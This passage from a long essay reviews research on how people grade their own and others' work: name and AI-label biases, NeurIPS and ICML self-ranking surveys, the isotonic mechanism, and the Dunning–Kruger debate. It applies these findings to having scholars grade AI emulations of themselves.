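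When readers guessed the ratings of people who had the same information as they did, their average guess was within 4 points of their own average rating, so they weren't simply bad at guessing. Another group, who saw no poem, estimated that Amichai's name would add 30 points. People who try to work out the effect of a name seem to use a theory about famous names that exaggerates the effect about threefold.

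The name may change how the poem reads. Bar-Hillel and colleagues had other readers describe the same poem, with or without the poet's name, on 24 scales such as rich to poor and sad to happy. The two descriptions followed nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.93. But on 22 of the 24 scales, readers who saw Amichai's name rated the poem closer to the adjective people associate more with good poetry, such as "rich" rather than "poor". Most of the differences were small, and only the one for "rich" remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Readers apparently saw the same poem either way, but thought it slightly better with Amichai's name. Bar-Hillel had a similar experience with a jacket from a friend, which seemed to look better in the mirror after the friend mentioned its famous designer.

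A poet's fame isn't the same as one's own name, and judging poems depends more on taste than judging arguments does. Still, if an original's name affects their reading in this way, telling them to allow for their bias could make the grades worse. An original who adds 2 points because of the label and then subtracts 6 to correct for it gives a grade that is 4 points too low instead of 2 points too high.

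A name's effect on grading may depend more on when the grader learns it than on what they are told to do about it. Bar-Hillel and colleagues describe a pub experiment in which drinkers who didn't know that one beer contained balsamic vinegar preferred it to the ordinary beer. Drinkers who were told before tasting preferred the ordinary beer, but those who were told afterwards judged the beers much as the uninformed drinkers did. If a grader has to learn who wrote an answer, it is probably better for them to learn it after reading the answer, and better still after grading it.

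Hiding names can deprive readers of useful information, however. Bar-Hillel and colleagues point out that a paper can be hard to follow because it is deep or because it is confused, and that the author's name can help a reader decide which. An original who knows that they wrote a cryptic paragraph may correctly conclude that there is an argument behind it. But the test should still hide names, because the original has to judge whether the emulation's paragraph has an argument behind it at all, and seeing their own name on it would encourage them to assume that it does.

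### "Made by AI"

The people running a test could truthfully say that a machine produced an emulation's answer. In *Artificial confidence?*, Dolan (2025) reports seven experiments by Taly Reich and Jacob Teeny, in which 6,801 people saw jokes, drawings, poems, stories or captions. Some people believed an AI system had made the work, and others believed a fellow participant had. Those who believed an AI had made it were more confident that they could do better themselves, especially if they thought AI had little talent for that kind of work.

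In one experiment, people read a cartoon caption and then wrote their own. Those who thought an AI system had written the first caption rated their own captions more highly, but outside judges found no difference in quality. The quality of the AI-labelled caption did not affect how highly people rated their own. So the AI label can distort a comparison even when the original marks the emulation fairly, because it can raise the original's opinion of their own answer.

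The effect disappeared when people read a factual explanation of rain instead of a story. Grading a research answer involves both kinds of judgment, since checking a proof is closer to judging the explanation of rain and choosing a promising research direction is closer to judging the story. An AI label might therefore have little effect on the grades for a proof and a large effect on the grades for a research agenda. Opinions of AI are also changing quickly, and a researcher who has watched AI systems settle famous problems may not look down on them as these participants did.

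Labelling work as a machine's doesn't always make people like it less. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, review earlier studies in which people preferred an algorithm's forecasts until they received feedback on the outcomes, and then preferred human ones. When the task was to extend a time series, the pattern was reversed.

The people running the test could also tell the original that the answer comes from "a version of you", though how true this is depends on the emulation. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions, and compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The same model with no information about the person scored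 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20. An emulation trained on a scholar's life's work may be much closer than that. But even a poor twin might get a better grade for being called "a version of you", since people favoured a theory about aliens merely because the instructions called it theirs.

The two descriptions could easily push the grade in opposite directions. In the earlier invented example, the emulation's answer has a true quality of 7 but gets 8.2 under blind grading because it resembles the original's work. Suppose "a version of you" raises the grade by 1 point, half of the 2-point label effect, and "a language model" lowers it by 1 point.

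| Description of the emulation's answer | Its grade | Original's own answer, with name | Stranger's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A version of you" | 9.2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| None | 8.2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| "A language model" | 7.2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

With the first description, the emulation's answer looks almost as good as the original's and far better than the stranger's. With the last, it looks much worse than the original's and slightly worse than the stranger's. The stranger's answer really is half a point better, so that last comparison is nearly right, but only because the penalty for being a machine roughly cancels the bonus for resembling the original. An original with a higher opinion of AI would give the bonus without the penalty.

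The people running a test can measure this by randomly assigning different descriptions to the emulation's answers and comparing the grades. They need many answers because a single original can't grade the same answer twice as if it were new. The most informative version would also describe some of the emulation's answers as the original's own, which is harder to arrange. About half of the people who got their own arguments back within minutes claimed to have noticed. In Bell and colleagues' first experiment, after a gap of months, only 10 of the 99 students suspected that the behaviours were their own. But those students had only ticked boxes, and the experimenters asked them an open question about the purpose of the study instead of describing the deception. A researcher is more likely to remember whether they wrote a particular argument about their own field.

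## Conference authors who predict and rank the fate of their own papers

A few large surveys show how researchers judge work they know is their own. The surveys come from machine learning, where people publish mainly at conferences that review full papers and reject most of them. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, received 9,034 papers from 23,882 authors in 2021. Four days after the deadline, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues began asking those authors how likely the conference was to accept each of their papers (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022).

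### Forecasts nearly three times too high

The question included NeurIPS's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%. The median forecast was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. More than one forecast in twenty was 100%. Low forecasts were accurate, but above 35%, papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to be accepted.

Respondents submitted 9,907 forecasts, only about 27% of those possible, so they may not have been typical. Their papers weren't unusually good, though, since 27% of their forecasts were for papers that were accepted. Some respondents may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the survey promised that no reviewer would.

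Authors with more reviewing experience made only slightly better forecasts, and the difference could be due to chance. Rastogi and colleagues measured each forecast's squared error, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Authors invited to review averaged 0.36, and those invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33. Someone who answered 21%, the figure given in the question, for every paper would have averaged about 0.19.

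Confusion about probability may explain part of the painters' optimism, but it is a less convincing explanation for machine learning researchers. Their overestimates still may not come from favouring themselves, since the buyers in the painting experiment also overestimated the chances about threefold. Nobody asked outsiders to forecast the fate of the same NeurIPS papers, so we can't calculate how much more optimistic researchers were about their own papers than outsiders would have been.

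The survey told authors that their forecast for a paper could differ from the grade they would give it. Rastogi and colleagues cite a much smaller survey, at an engineering education conference, that came closer to asking for a grade. In it, 75% of the authors rated their own paper above the reviewers' average, though some of them may grade all papers generously.

### Which of my papers is best?

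NeurIPS authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. Rastogi and colleagues took pairs of papers by the same author and compared the ranking with three other things, leaving out ties:

| Author's ranking compared with | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|
| The same author's forecasts | 7.4% |
| A co-author's ranking | 32% |
| The conference's decisions, where it accepted only one | 34% |

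In those 7.4% of cases, authors gave the paper they thought was better a lower chance of acceptance, perhaps because it was more ambitious or harder to explain. These authors evidently distinguished a paper's quality from its likely reception. In the other 93%, the two rankings agreed, which could mean that authors expect reviewers to reward quality, or that one overall impression produced both answers.

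A random ranking would disagree with the decisions half the time, so authors know something about the order of their papers, but 34% is a lot of disagreement. The results were similar at another big conference, ICML, in 2023. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors, after telling them that the rankings wouldn't affect any decision. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave authors' top-ranked papers 4.80 on average and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. The conference accepted about 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones.

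For 42.2% of authors, the paper they ranked lowest scored at least as high as the one they ranked highest. On average, authors had predicted a 36.6% chance of this, less than 6 points too low. At NeurIPS, the average forecast of acceptance was about 42 points too high. The questions and conferences differ, but authors seem fairly realistic about how much reviewers will agree with their ranking and far too optimistic about whether their papers will be accepted.

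### Can peer review tell who is right?

When authors and reviewers disagree, the reviewers may be wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) gives a correlation of only 0.445 between one human reviewer's score and the average score of the other reviewers. The NeurIPS 2021 organisers sent 10% of the papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of those papers.

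Noisy reviewing changes which papers get in, but the conference still accepts about a quarter of them, so the forecasts should still average about 25%. An author who thinks acceptance is random has even more reason to predict 25%.

Noise matters much more for the rankings. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers and disagree on 23% of them, the second accepts about 54% of the papers that the first accepted and 15% of those it rejected. Given one paper that the first committee accepted and one that it rejected, the second would reverse their order about 7% of the time and give both the same decision about 47% of the time. If it broke those ties with a coin toss, it would disagree with the first committee's ranking about 31% of the time.

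That is close to the authors' 34%. The calculation is rough, because a real committee could do better than a coin toss using its scores, while two papers by the same author may be harder to tell apart than two random ones. But it suggests that authors rank their own papers about as well as a second set of reviewers would, or not much worse.

Co-authors disagree about how to rank their shared papers 32% of the time, which noisy reviewers can't explain. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively, since even the people who know them best disagree. Co-authors may also each prefer the paper they did more work on, consistent with the IKEA effect, but the survey didn't test this.

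Authors do better when their rankings are compared with later citations. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations to the ICML 2023 papers over 16 months. Papers that authors had ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, although 5 had been ranked last by at least one.

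Among accepted papers, the authors' favourites averaged 27.4 citations and their least favourites 13.8. When Su and colleagues sorted the same authors' papers by final review score instead, the highest-scored averaged 25.6 and the lowest-scored 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice but had a lower review score than their other submissions.

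The result remained after the team adjusted for self-citation and for how early a paper appeared online. But authors can promote the paper they like best by giving talks about it or building on it, so their preference may have caused some of the extra citations. Citations also measure popularity, which an author might predict well while being wrong about quality.

### The isotonic mechanism

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, but they also want high scores. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed a way to use the knowledge without taking the author's word for how good the papers are. It is called the *isotonic mechanism*, and it has three steps:

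1. Before seeing any reviews, the author ranks their papers from best to worst.
2. Reviewers score the papers as usual.
3. The conference replaces the scores with the nearest ones that respect the author's ranking.

"Nearest" means that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible. If *y₁* to *yₙ* are the reviewers' scores, in the author's order, the new scores *r₁* to *rₙ* solve

*minimise (y₁ − r₁)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ*

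When a paper has a higher score than the one ranked just above it, both get the average of their two scores, and the averaging continues until the scores no longer conflict with the ranking. Scores that already agree with the ranking don't change.

Suppose an author has three papers, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 7, 6 and 4, and reviewers score them 5, 7 and 3. The author truthfully ranks them A, B, C. B's score is higher than A's, which contradicts the ranking, so both become their average, 6, and C stays at 3. The sum of the squared errors falls from 6 to 2.

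To see why the author would tell the truth, suppose the errors on A and B were as likely to fall the other way round, making the scores 8, 4 and 3. Suppose also that the author values a score at its square, so going from 7 to 8 is worth more than going from 3 to 4. The table gives the adjusted scores of A, B and C in each case.

| Ranking the author gives | If reviewers score 5, 7, 3 | If reviewers score 8, 4, 3 | Average worth |
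|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A, B, C | 6, 6, 3 (worth 81) | 8, 4, 3 (worth 89) | 85 |
| Dishonest: B, A, C | 5, 7, 3 (worth 83) | 6, 6, 3 (worth 81) | 82 |

In the first case, lying would have given the author a better result, but the author has to rank the papers before knowing how the errors fall, and an honest ranking does better on average. The adjustment never changes the total of an author's scores, which is 15 throughout the table. The ranking changes how spread out the scores are, and an honest one keeps them further apart on average, which benefits an author who especially values high scores.

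Su proved that honesty is the best policy in general, under three assumptions:

- **The author's benefit is additive and convex.** The worth of the papers adds up, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the point before. Su defends this by noting that the highest scores bring talks and awards.
- **The author knows the true order.** They don't need to know the actual qualities. An author who is unsure should still give the most accurate ranking they can.
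- **The reviewers' errors are exchangeable.** Any pattern of errors is just as likely to fall on the papers in one order as in another.

Under the same assumptions, the adjusted scores are on average at least as accurate as the original ones. The advantage grows with the number of papers. If the reviewers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the range of quality stays the same, ranking eight times as many papers multiplies the total squared error of the original scores by eight but only about doubles the upper limit on that of the adjusted scores.

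In *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, Su (2022) asked what else a conference could get authors to reveal honestly in this way. If honesty must be the best strategy for every author with a convex benefit, only questions that compare the author's own papers will get honest answers. Asking for exact grades gives the author a reason to inflate them. With a single paper there is nothing to compare, so no informative question works. This method therefore can't give an original a reason to be honest about one answer considered alone.

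### Where honesty stops paying

Many authors care mainly about getting papers accepted, and for them the convexity assumption fails. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, describe an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones. If the papers score 9, 5 and 5 and the conference accepts anything above 6, an honest ranking gets one paper in. If the author ranks the outstanding paper last, the mechanism averages all three scores to 6.33, and all three papers get in.

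The trick is risky. If the outstanding paper had scored 7, all three would have ended up at 5.67, and the author would have lost the one acceptance that an honest ranking would have secured. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) found in simulations with two papers that ranking honestly is usually the better strategy even for authors who care only about acceptance, unless the papers differ greatly in quality. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that reviewers read an author's papers in the order the author gives and have the option to stop after a bad one, so an author who puts the best paper last risks having it go unread.

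The errors may not be exchangeable either. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) warns that standards differ between areas, so an author may know that one of their papers will get harsher reviewers.

The assumption that authors know the true order is more worrying for the grading of emulations. Su's proofs cover people who know the true ranking and might hide it, but someone with a sincere bias will honestly report a wrong one. Rastogi and colleagues dispute this assumption, arguing that co-authors' rankings conflict too often to be treated as a gold standard. Su suggests averaging the adjusted scores with the original ones when the author is unsure, which limits the damage from a wrong ranking.

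### Rankings at ICML, 2023 to 2026

Su and colleagues tested the mechanism on the ICML 2023 rankings. They picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it to fit the authors' rankings, and checked whether it came closer to the average of the paper's other scores. The squared error fell by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

This figure may overstate how well informed authors are. If two papers are equally good, ranking them by coin toss still reduces the expected squared error by a quarter, because half the time it means averaging their two noisy scores. So averaging alone could explain part of the improvement.

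In another check, the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores included 32 that the conference had chosen for oral presentation. When the team reversed the rankings of a random 20% of authors, the number fell to 26, so the authors' rankings do contain information. But the top papers by raw review score alone included 31, so the rankings added hardly anything to the review scores for identifying the papers chosen for oral presentation.

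These tests also compare authors' judgments only with what other reviewers think. Su and colleagues describe the target as the average score that a very large number of reviewers, say 1,000, would give, so the tests can't detect a mistake that authors and reviewers share.

ICML collected rankings again for 2,184 papers in 2024 and 3,171 in 2025, but the rankings first had consequences in 2026. According to Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, the conference calculates the adjusted scores and flags papers whose adjusted and original scores are far apart. The flags go to the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and can re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. The conference doesn't use the adjusted scores directly to accept or reject papers.

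The flag doesn't show whether the authors think more or less of the paper than the reviewers do. This keeps the authors' opinion from swaying the area chairs and makes it harder for authors to benefit from a false ranking. Taking part is optional, and an author who ranks all their papers equal leaves the scores unchanged.

Su and Su support the policy with evidence of accuracy from 2023, when the rankings didn't count. Of the authors surveyed then, 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. In May, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators on the 2023 experiment, that a randomised experiment was under way at ICML 2026 and that they expected to report its findings later in the year. One round may not settle whether rankings are accurate when they count, because authors can try different strategies from year to year, as Wang and Shi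 (2025) point out in *From Authors to Reviewers*.

### Bias that cancels and bias that doesn't

The conference results are encouraging about order and discouraging about level, and a line of algebra shows how both can be true of the same person. When someone compares two pieces of work,

*difference in grades = difference in quality + difference in bias*

An author who overrates each of their papers by 3 points still ranks them correctly, because the bias is the same for every paper. Wang and Shi make the same point about reviewers, whose general harshness doesn't affect how they rank the papers they read. In simulations modelled on ICML 2023, they used reviewers' rankings to adjust the average scores. This reduced the typical error from 0.85 to 0.75 when some reviewers were harsher than others, and slightly increased it when none were.

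The biases don't cancel when an original compares their own answer with an emulation's. In the invented example from the start, with names shown, the original overrates their own answers by 3.5 points and the emulation's by 1.2. Suppose that they now grade three of their own answers and one of the emulation's:

| Answer | True quality | Bias | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's first | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
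| Original's second | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Original's third | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Emulation's | 7 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

The original ranks their own three answers correctly but puts the emulation's answer, the best of the four, third. Asking for a ranking instead of grades wouldn't help, because the ranking would contain the same mistake. Showing that this person ranks their own papers very well wouldn't help either, because that skill doesn't depend on the 2.3-point difference in bias.

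Authors may not be equally biased towards all their own papers. In their *Rejoinder*, Su and colleagues acknowledge that authors may favour papers on which they are first author, or papers by students who need a job. They discuss this as strategic behaviour, but authors could also sincerely think better of the papers they care about most. They may also overrate their weakest papers the most, as the experiments with returned arguments suggested. An author will rank two papers correctly only if any extra bias towards the worse one is smaller than the difference in quality.

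An original could probably rank several answers by the same emulation fairly well, because they are all likely to get a similar bonus for resemblance. Comparing two versions of the emulation is less reliable. In the invented example, a new version with a resemblance of 0.8 gains 0.6 points over an old one with 0.4 without being any better, and the people building it might mistake this for progress.

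The isotonic mechanism suggests a way to use what the original knows while keeping this bias out of the comparison. Outside graders could score all the answers, and the original could rank their own answers and the emulation's separately. Adjusting the scores within each set to fit its ranking wouldn't change the set's average, so the outside graders alone would determine whether the emulation is as good as the original on average. The original's rankings could still help the people running the test find the emulation's best answers.

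## Test-takers who cannot tell how well they did

An original's rankings are useful only if the original can tell good answers from bad ones, which takes knowledge as well as honesty. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people often need the same knowledge to do a task well as to judge how well they did it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar may break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence. This is the best-known explanation of the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the finding that people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most.

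### Humour, logic and grammar

Kruger and Dunning tested four groups of students at Cornell University. One group of 65 rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Another group took a grammar test, and the other two took logic tests. Afterwards, the students estimated their percentile, meaning the percentage of fellow students they had beaten.

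| Test | Lowest quarter, actual | Lowest quarter, estimated | Highest quarter, actual | Highest quarter, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (45 students) | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar (84 students) | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Logic with cards (140 students) | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

On the humour test, the students estimated only their general ability. The lowest-scoring quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 58th. The highest quarter again underestimated themselves. Across the four tests, the lowest quarter overestimated their ability by about 50 percentile points, and everyone else by about 6.

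The lowest quarter also overestimated how many questions they had got right. On the first logic test they thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, but the true figure was 9.6. That is a large error, but Scientific American points out that the overestimation looks much larger when people are compared with their peers than when their estimates are compared with their own scores.

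### Grading other people's tests

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the students who had scored in the lowest and highest quarters, and all 36 came. Each student received five tests completed by classmates and judged how many of the 20 questions each classmate had answered correctly. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's scores, and the students knew this.

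The correlation between the grades a student gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 in the highest quarter of students and 0.37 in the lowest. The highest quarter's grades were off by about 1.8 questions per test, and the lowest quarter's by about 3.5. The weaker students were worse at grading, and neither vanity nor pride in their own work can explain the difference, because all the students were grading other people's work.

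The difference only just reached statistical significance, and Kruger and Dunning reported only how accurate the total marks were. Knowing which errors each grader missed would be more useful. A student who believes a false grammar rule should pass every classmate who makes the same mistake and mark down everyone who gets it right.

The graders then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated how they had done. The lowest quarter had now seen better answers than their own but didn't lower their estimates. The highest quarter raised their percentile estimates, which made them more accurate, but didn't change their estimates of how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the strong students had known roughly how well they had done, but had assumed that their classmates had done about as well. Expert originals might likewise expect too much of strangers, so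 it would be sensible to let the originals read several strangers' answers before grading any.

### Ten minutes of training

Each problem in the last test showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". Students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. In this example, the answer is A and 4, because only a card with a vowel and an even number can break the rule. A common mistake is to choose A and 7, but nothing on the back of the 7 could break the rule.

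The lowest-scoring quarter of students got 0.3 of the ten problems right on average and thought they had got 5.5 right. Kruger and Dunning then gave half of all the students a short training packet on testing such rules, while the other half spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterward, all the students marked each answer on their own test as right or wrong.

Among students who scored in the lowest quarter, those with training correctly graded an average of 9.3 of their own ten answers, compared with only 3.5 for those without it. The trained students lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

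Tossing a coin would have graded about five answers correctly, more than the untrained students managed. They had probably used the same wrong method on problem after problem and then used it again to check their answers, which would explain why they did worse than chance. Training fixed this by teaching students the right method, but nobody can write a training packet like that for an open research question.

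### How much of the pattern is statistics

Critics argue that much of the Dunning–Kruger pattern would appear even if weak and strong performers were equally good at judging their own performance. One reason is *regression to the mean*. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Most people are bad at guessing their percentile, so their guesses bunch together, and people at the bottom mostly guess too high. People also tend to believe they are better than average, which raises their guesses overall.

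Suppose that everybody guesses by the same rule, with random errors that average out:

*guess = 60 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)*

The 0.2 means that people have only a little insight into how well they did, since someone who ranks 10 percentile points higher guesses only 2 points higher. The 60 reflects people's belief that they are better than average, and replacing it with 50 removes that optimism.

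| Quarter | Actual percentile | Guess without optimism | Error | Guess with optimism | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 42.5 | +30 | 52.5 | +40 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47.5 | +10 | 57.5 | +20 |
| Third | 62.5 | 52.5 | −10 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 57.5 | −30 | 67.5 | −20 |

The last column looks much like the Cornell results, although everyone in the example has equal insight. Kruger and Dunning had argued that regression couldn't be the whole explanation, because the lowest quarter were much further off than the highest. Adding optimism to regression produces that difference. The training result is harder to explain this way, because the students' scores were already fixed when the training changed their estimates.

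People can also be overoptimistic when they know their own ability well. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) studied players who knew how good they were compared with others and remembered their past results without bias. They still made overconfident predictions, despite accurate feedback after each session. Similarly, the conference authors who overestimated their chances of acceptance had just read the real acceptance rate.

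Sorting people by their scores on the same test they are judging adds another distortion. Some people land in the lowest quarter through bad luck, which makes a reasonable estimate look inflated. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by using 48 visual puzzles to measure the skill of 151 students and graduates, then giving them 90 more. Participants rated their confidence after each of these 90 and estimated their overall performance at the end. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared again.

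McIntosh and colleagues then tested whether weak performers were worse at judging themselves. A statistic called d′ measures how reliably someone picks the right answer. Another, meta-d′, measures in the same units how reliably their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Dividing one by the other shows how well people judge their answers, given what they know:

*metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′*

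At an efficiency of 1, a person's confidence reflects all the information that went into their answers. Weak performers had a lower meta-d′, so they were worse at telling which of their answers were right. But their efficiency was no lower than strong performers', which suggests they made equally good use of poorer information. They were also less confident than strong performers. Their low scores accounted for the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and differences in metacognition, if anything, slightly reduced it.

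McIntosh and colleagues conclude that this refutes Kruger and Dunning's explanation. The dispute matters less to someone who needs reliable grades, because both sides agree that people who know less about a task are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They disagree about whether those people are also worse at using what they know.

McIntosh and colleagues allow for an exception, in which people who consistently follow a wrong rule can give wrong answers with high confidence. That probably describes the untrained students with the cards, and it also describes an expert who has misremembered a theorem for twenty years.

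### Judging one's own ideas

Logic puzzles have right answers, but a proposed research agenda can be good or bad in many ways. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024), Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues asked 425 adults, and later another 317, to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick. Participants assessed their own creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with others. Independent raters scored their ideas.

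Sorting people into quarters produced the Dunning–Kruger pattern in all eight comparisons, but newer methods mostly didn't. The Glejser test checks whether weak performers' self-assessments are more scattered than strong performers', after allowing for the general relationship between self-assessment and performance. It found a small effect in four of the eight comparisons. Quadratic regression checks whether self-assessment follows performance more closely as performance rises. It found this pattern in only one comparison, and the second study didn't reproduce the result.

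Participants tended to be slightly modest when they compared themselves with others. After the task in the first study, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated themselves by about 24 percentile points, and the highest-scoring quarter underestimated themselves by about 38. At Cornell, the lowest quarter had been further off than the highest. The equation above predicts this reversal if the 60 is replaced by a number below 50, which is more evidence that the usual pattern depends on general optimism.

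People at every level had little idea how creative they had been. Their self-assessments correlated with the raters' scores at 0.14 to 0.31, although unreliable scores may have lowered these correlations. Skurnik and Kenett (2026), in *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity*, also found that people's ratings of their own ideas often differed from scores for originality and usefulness. They describe earlier work in which people judged the originality of their ideas partly by the order they thought of them.

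A sudden feeling of insight can also mislead people. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, the participants had recorded their most creative idea, noted whether it came with an "Aha!" moment, and rated its creativity on a seven-point scale. Six months later they rated the same ideas again. The writers' ratings of their "Aha!" ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Ratings of ideas without an "Aha!" rose in both groups.

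McGuinness and colleagues suggest that insight is more trustworthy in physics because physicists tend to work on problems with a definite solution. But physicists and writers differ in many other ways, and only the people who had the ideas rated them. So the team also ran an experiment in which 100 people recruited online thought of uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. They rated how strong a feeling of insight they had with each idea, from 0 to 10, and how creative the idea was, from 1 to 5. Two other people rated the ideas' creativity without knowing those ratings.

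For each extra point of insight people felt, they rated their own idea 0.27 points higher, while outside raters rated it only 0.08 points higher. The comparison is between ideas by the same person, so it doesn't matter how generously that person rates in general.

The same people also solved word puzzles with a single right answer, such as finding a word that goes with "board", "magic" and "death" (the answer is "black"). The correlation between insight and being right averaged 0.59 on these puzzles, while the correlation between insight and the outside raters' creativity scores averaged only 0.16.

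Originals may remember the excitement of having an idea in their own answer, but they have no such memory of a stranger's idea. This would lead them to overrate their own answer, particularly if it proposes a research direction rather than a proof. They might also overrate an emulation's answer that repeats one of their old insights, although nobody in these experiments judged a copy of their own idea.

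### Checking answers from an AI system

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question. On average, they answered 12.98 questions correctly but thought they had answered 16.50. In an earlier study without AI, people had averaged 9.45 on the same questions.

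ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so participants' own judgment didn't, on average, improve on its answers. They also had little sense of which answers were wrong, with confidence averaging 82 out of 100 on correct answers and 77 on wrong ones. People who knew more about the technology were slightly worse at estimating their scores.

The Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared in the team's statistical model, but people at every level overestimated their own scores, by about 3.5 questions on average, possibly mainly because they overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would have answered 17.74 questions correctly on its own, which was about 4 too many.

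*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on this research, reports that the overestimation persisted in a second experiment with 452 people. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, so wanting to be accurate evidently wasn't enough to prevent overestimation. These participants used a 2024 model. Current models would probably get nearly all of these questions right, so an estimate of 16.5 might be too low. Overestimation is more likely to remain on open research questions, where fluent answers can still be wrong.

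### The shared blind spot

When an emulation has learned a mistaken belief from the original's papers, the original is in the same position as the students with the cards, because the original checks the emulation's answer against the same belief that produced it. Hiding who wrote the answer doesn't prevent this. A stranger who gets the point right will contradict the original and may lose marks for it.

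Critics of personalised models have raised this worry too. How much it matters depends on how many of the emulation's errors are copied from the original. In an invented example, an emulation makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. Sixty of the false claims repeat the original's mistaken beliefs, and the other 40 are new slips, such as a wrong sign or a misquoted result. The original misses all the copied errors but catches 90% of the slips. An independent judge, who knows the work less well but doesn't share the original's mistaken beliefs, catches 60% of each kind.

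| Kind of error | Number | Original catches | Independent judge catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied beliefs | 60 | 0 | 36 |
| New slips | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 60 |

The original is much better at finding slips but finds fewer errors overall, and would put the error rate at 3.6% when it is really 10%. In general, the original catches more errors than the judge only if

*share of errors that are copied < 1 − (judge's catch rate ÷ original's catch rate for slips)*

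In this example, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third. The original is the worse checker because 60% of the errors are copied.

Improving the emulation can make this worse. Suppose a new version makes only 10 slips but still copies all 60 mistaken beliefs. Total errors fall by 30%, from 100 to 70, and the errors found by the independent judge also fall by 30%, from 60 to 42. But the errors found by the original fall by 75%, from 36 to 9, so the original will think the emulation has improved far more than it has.

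Originals sometimes catch copied errors. When people were shown their own invalid arguments as someone else's, they rejected about two thirds of them, but many of those errors may have been careless. Hiding the author is much less likely to help people reject a false belief they have held for years. If the original in the example caught a fifth of the copied errors, they would find 48 errors in total, still fewer than the judge's 60.

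The judge's advantage shrinks if the judge is a colleague who shares half of the original's mistaken beliefs. The colleague misses the 30 errors that come from those shared beliefs and catches 60% of the other 70. That makes 42 errors caught, only slightly more than the original's 36.

Planting false claims in the answers and counting how many the original catches would mostly measure how well the original spots slips. Testers would naturally plant claims they know are false, and the original would probably know it too, so a score of 90% would be falsely reassuring. It would be more informative to collect points on which competent outsiders have disputed the original's published work, check whether the emulation repeats the original's position, and ask somebody else to decide who is right.

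### Where an expert original is the better judge

Most originals are closer to Cornell's strongest students than to its weakest, at least in their own field. They know which condition a theorem needs and which promising approach they tried for six months and never wrote up. The strongest students' grades were about half as far off as the weakest students', and originals should have a similar advantage over a less knowledgeable judge wherever their beliefs are sound.

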